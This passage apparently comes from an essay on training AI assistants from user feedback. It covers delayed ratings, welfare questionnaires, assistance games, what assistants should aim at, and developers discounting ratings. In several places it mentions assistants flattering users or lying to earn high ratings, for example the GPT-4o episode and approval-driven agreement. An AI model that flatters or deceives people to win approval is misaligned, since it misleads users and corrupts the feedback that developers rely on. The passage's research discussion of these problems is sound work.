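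Simulating consequences is easier than observing real ones. The simulated outcome also does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot improve it by lying. A simulator that consistently overrates some options could still do damage, because a chatbot would score well by recommending them. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K than how a friendship will look in a year. In the trial with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so hindsight revealed bad purchases but not missed bargains.

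The researchers in that trial gave participants their requirements, so it was clear what counted as a good outcome. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried later ratings with people's own questions in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as travel, shopping and homework. When a related email appeared in their inbox, the extension asked for the ratings again. Over two weeks, it collected both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

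Ratings of trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another raised his scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. Trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with five tests, a result that weak could easily be chance. Nobody rated a conversation a second time without a related email, so the drop may also reflect the passage of time or being asked. One participant reported that the repeated questions had made her more suspicious of the assistant's praise. The deployment involved eight people and mostly homework questions, so it is better evidence that developers can collect second ratings than of what those ratings would show.

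Second ratings can also mislead. A user who quit her job may defend the decision because she cannot undo it, and the people whom the advice harmed most may have stopped using the assistant. If 100 people followed similar advice and only the 40 who still use the assistant reply, their answers may not represent the other 60.

### Adding measures of welfare

A developer can also ask people how they are doing, not only what they thought of an answer. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. They suggest following up with users days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and measures tied to each user's particular decision. They would first use these measures to evaluate systems, and train on them only once researchers had shown that they work.

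Such questionnaires cannot score single answers. Suppose one version of an assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, about half the effect of a month without Facebook. A researcher would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could run such a trial to compare two versions, but it could not tell from the result which of the thousands of answers made the difference. Developers could use such trials to set the weights on signals that are easier to collect. If versions with high immediate ratings regularly do no better on welfare, but versions with few regrets a month later do, they can give less weight to immediate ratings and more to later regret.

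Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to bring long-term effects into training, each requiring more resources than the last. Developers could score individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. They could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and reward each reply by that prediction. Finally, they could compare whole conversations by how users fared. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes her. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply on any one evening, but hearing it for weeks can keep her from facing the situation, and developers would not detect this by rating single replies.

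Each method replaces one uncertain inference with another. A reply that invites a user to see her partner's side may deserve a high score in an ordinary quarrel but a low one if the partner is abusive. Developers would have to check this feature of replies against outcomes, as they do with ratings.

### Staying uncertain about what the user wants

Instead of correcting the evidence before training, the developer could build an assistant that weighs evidence during the conversation. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this framework under another name in 2016. The assistant starts with a probability for each goal the person might have and revises these probabilities as the person acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026)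 describes this process for a robot helping to build a shape out of blocks.

Suppose the café planner asks for help with a letter of resignation. The assistant thinks it 60% likely that she wants the letter and 40% likely that she wants to talk through the decision. Giving her the one she wants is worth 10, and giving her the other is worth nothing. Writing the letter immediately has an expected value of 6. Asking first has a value of 9, because the interruption subtracts 1. If the assistant were 95% sure she wanted the letter, writing it immediately would have an expected value of 9.5, so asking would no longer be worthwhile. An assistant trained to get the highest rating for its next reply has much less reason to ask.

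Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, showed that such an assistant can work in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a Minecraft player build a house whose plan only the player can see. A simulated player completed 71% of the house in about 200 actions alone, and 80% in 158 actions with the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, the assistant treated this correction as evidence about the whole plan and removed the other extra blocks.

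Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the framework removes the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's actual goal and not on her feedback. That holds only to the extent that the assistant interprets her feedback correctly. If it assumes that people approve only of what serves their goals, it will treat the café planner's delight as strong evidence that she needed praise. An assistance game still relies on the 90% and 55% figures, but as part of the assistant's model of the user, and Laidlaw and colleagues stress how much depends on that model's accuracy.

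The Minecraft player also has a definite plan, and the framework assumes that completing it is the right result. An assistance game improves the inference from behaviour to preference, but not the inference from preference to welfare, unless the developer defines the hidden goal as the user's welfare and can say how her behaviour depends on it.

Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes assistants that ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption. Its experiments use language models in place of human users, though the researchers deliberately gave the assistant an inaccurate picture of them, as it would have of real people. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cautions that clarifying a user's preferences does not guarantee a good recommendation. It proposes judging such assistants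 by the reliance they encourage as well as by their immediate benefit.

### What the assistant should aim at

A developer who weights ratings well still has to decide what the ratings are evidence of. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things a developer might want a system to follow. They call for different responses when a user who has just had a bad meeting asks an assistant to make her resignation letter harsher.

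| What the assistant follows | What it might do with the letter |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Make every sentence harsher |
| Her intentions | Make the letter firm while keeping it usable as a resignation |
| Her revealed preferences | Agree with her warmly, since she has rated such replies highly before |
| Her informed preferences | Point out that she would lose a bonus due next month, because she would wait if she knew |
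| Her interests or well-being | Consider what leaving would do to her income, health and career |
| Values | Also consider whether the letter is fair to the colleague it accuses |

Ratings bear most directly on the third row. On the evidential account, they can also support conclusions about the fifth, and learning her informed preference helps in reaching those conclusions. Gabriel favours the last row, on which a system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Even perfect evidence of a user's welfare would not be enough to meet that standard, because the colleague's interests count too.

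*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as basic. It argues that people form preferences by judging options on several values, such as security and freedom, and then trading these values off. Sometimes they cannot make this trade-off, and so have no preference between, say, two careers. A reward model that scores each career will supply a ranking the person does not have, and an assistant that follows it may push them towards one career.

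Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming at informed preferences solves part of the problem, since people often change their minds because they have learned something. But people also change by taking up a new way of life or by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, and in those cases neither the earlier nor the later preference need be better informed. They conclude that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants, helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best one, and gives her values priority over a passing request.

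They also think that training on feedback already works this way, despite how developers describe it. Raters usually say whether a reply was helpful or harmful, not what would be best for themselves, so their ratings are evidence of how well the reply met a standard. Like Hausman and McPherson, they treat preferences as evidence, but of something other than welfare, and this difference affects training. Suppose an assistant lays out the café's likely costs fairly, the user goes ahead, and the café fails. Anderson and colleagues would reward conversations that end in less regret, so their approach would tend to disfavor this one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could still count it as good assistance. Judging by standards avoids penalizing good advice for bad luck, but it can miss advice that meets every standard and still regularly leaves people worse off. A developer with enough conversations could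 use outcomes to find such patterns and then revise the standard.

Kanwal and Tran also consider how a person's preferences develop. They want her short-term wants and long-term commitments to stay reasonably compatible, and they want her to endorse the result when she looks back. Her endorsement alone is a weak test, because an assistant that has changed what she wants has also changed how she judges the result. They therefore combine it with the limits on influence and factual error. When the assistant is unsure what is good for her, it should keep her options open.

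Being as cautious as possible does not solve the problem. Micah Carroll and colleagues, whose work Kanwal and Tran build on, considered a rule under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, but in realistic cases little else might. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers have to make value judgements about which changes in people count as improvements.

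AI companies have made some of these judgements in public. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, to avoid encouraging reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, and to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to flatter users and to support their ties with other people. If a request seems to conflict with a user's broader goals, the model should typically voice its concern and then respect the user's decision. These rules cover how a model behaves in conversation, but not how much a thumbs-up should count in training. Training heavily on approval would undermine those rules, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

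### The developer's power to discount

A developer who is allowed to discount user feedback could use that power to impose her own idea of a good life, or to serve her employer. Suppose users give a thumbs-down whenever the assistant recommends a partner company's products. If she declares these users uninformed and sets their reliability at 50%, their complaints have no effect, however many there are. She could do the same to users who like a political view, religious practice or style of humour she dislikes. Nudges and cigarette taxes raise similar worries about paternalism, but here one company sets the weights for hundreds of millions of people, who cannot see them.

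A developer who counted every rating equally would still have this power, because they would decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how much weight to give ratings relative to other signals. Equal weighting also assumes that the café planner's approval is as informative as the spreadsheet user's, which is probably false.

The developer can make her discounts testable. In the café example, she claimed that approval of flattering answers is 55% reliable. If that is right and later reports are 80% reliable, about 47% of the users who approved should later report that the advice went badly. If their approval were 90% reliable, only about 26% would. If follow-ups find a figure near 26%, she was wrong and should restore the weight. The check relies on users' own later judgements, so she cannot pass it merely by preferring a different outcome. It would help if she fixed the weights before learning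 which version of the assistant they favour, and if people outside the company could inspect them. She should also have to state why she thinks a rating is unreliable. Users' inability to check a claim is a reason to discount their rating, but her belief that they liked the wrong answer is not.

Anderson and colleagues would also let users choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. Users could overrule it or switch modes at any time, and the company would disclose what each mode optimises for. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and screen design could still steer people, and want these audited as well.

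These safeguards do not make the developer neutral. To test a discount, she has to decide what counts as advice going badly, and a hedonist and an objective-list theorist would ask different follow-up questions. Letting users say in their own words what they had hoped for reduces her influence on the answer, though some users will have got those hopes from the assistant.

#### Ratings and instructions

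Discounting a rating in training differs from overriding an instruction. When the café planner presses thumbs-up, she reports a reaction, and the company uses it to decide how to answer other people. The company wrongs nobody if it concludes that her reaction is weak evidence. When she says she has decided to resign and asks for help with the letter, she is making a decision about her own life. Respect for that decision is a reason to help her even if the developer is confident she will regret it. The assistant can mention the bonus once and then write the letter.

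A developer could blur this line by accident. If she discounts all approval of warm replies, her assistant may be unable to be warm when a grieving user asks for it. Discounting in training should therefore change the assistant's default behavior but leave it able to follow requests for something else. Some requests do need limits, such as when a user who believes that his family is spying on him asks the assistant to confirm it. The developer should justify that limit by the danger to him and his family.

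When ratings and other measures conflict, the developer can often find a reason to discount one of them. If a program fails a test, the failure should outweigh a high rating, and a rating given after the outcome should replace the one given before it. If a user's mood fell in a month when she also lost her job, her mood score is weak evidence about the assistant.

Conflicts are harder to resolve when neither measure has a defeater, which is Hersch's problem again. For example, the friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial left some people wanting more AI companionship without measurably improving their health. A developer who trains the friendliness away is treating the health scores as the better measure of welfare, while one who increases it is relying on people's wish for more companionship. The evidence alone justifies neither choice. A developer could instead keep a moderate default,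 tell users what the trial found, and let them choose a friendlier or cooler version. That would be a poor way to settle cases where the harm falls on someone else, such as the friend who never receives an apology, because the user's choice is not evidence of the friend's welfare.
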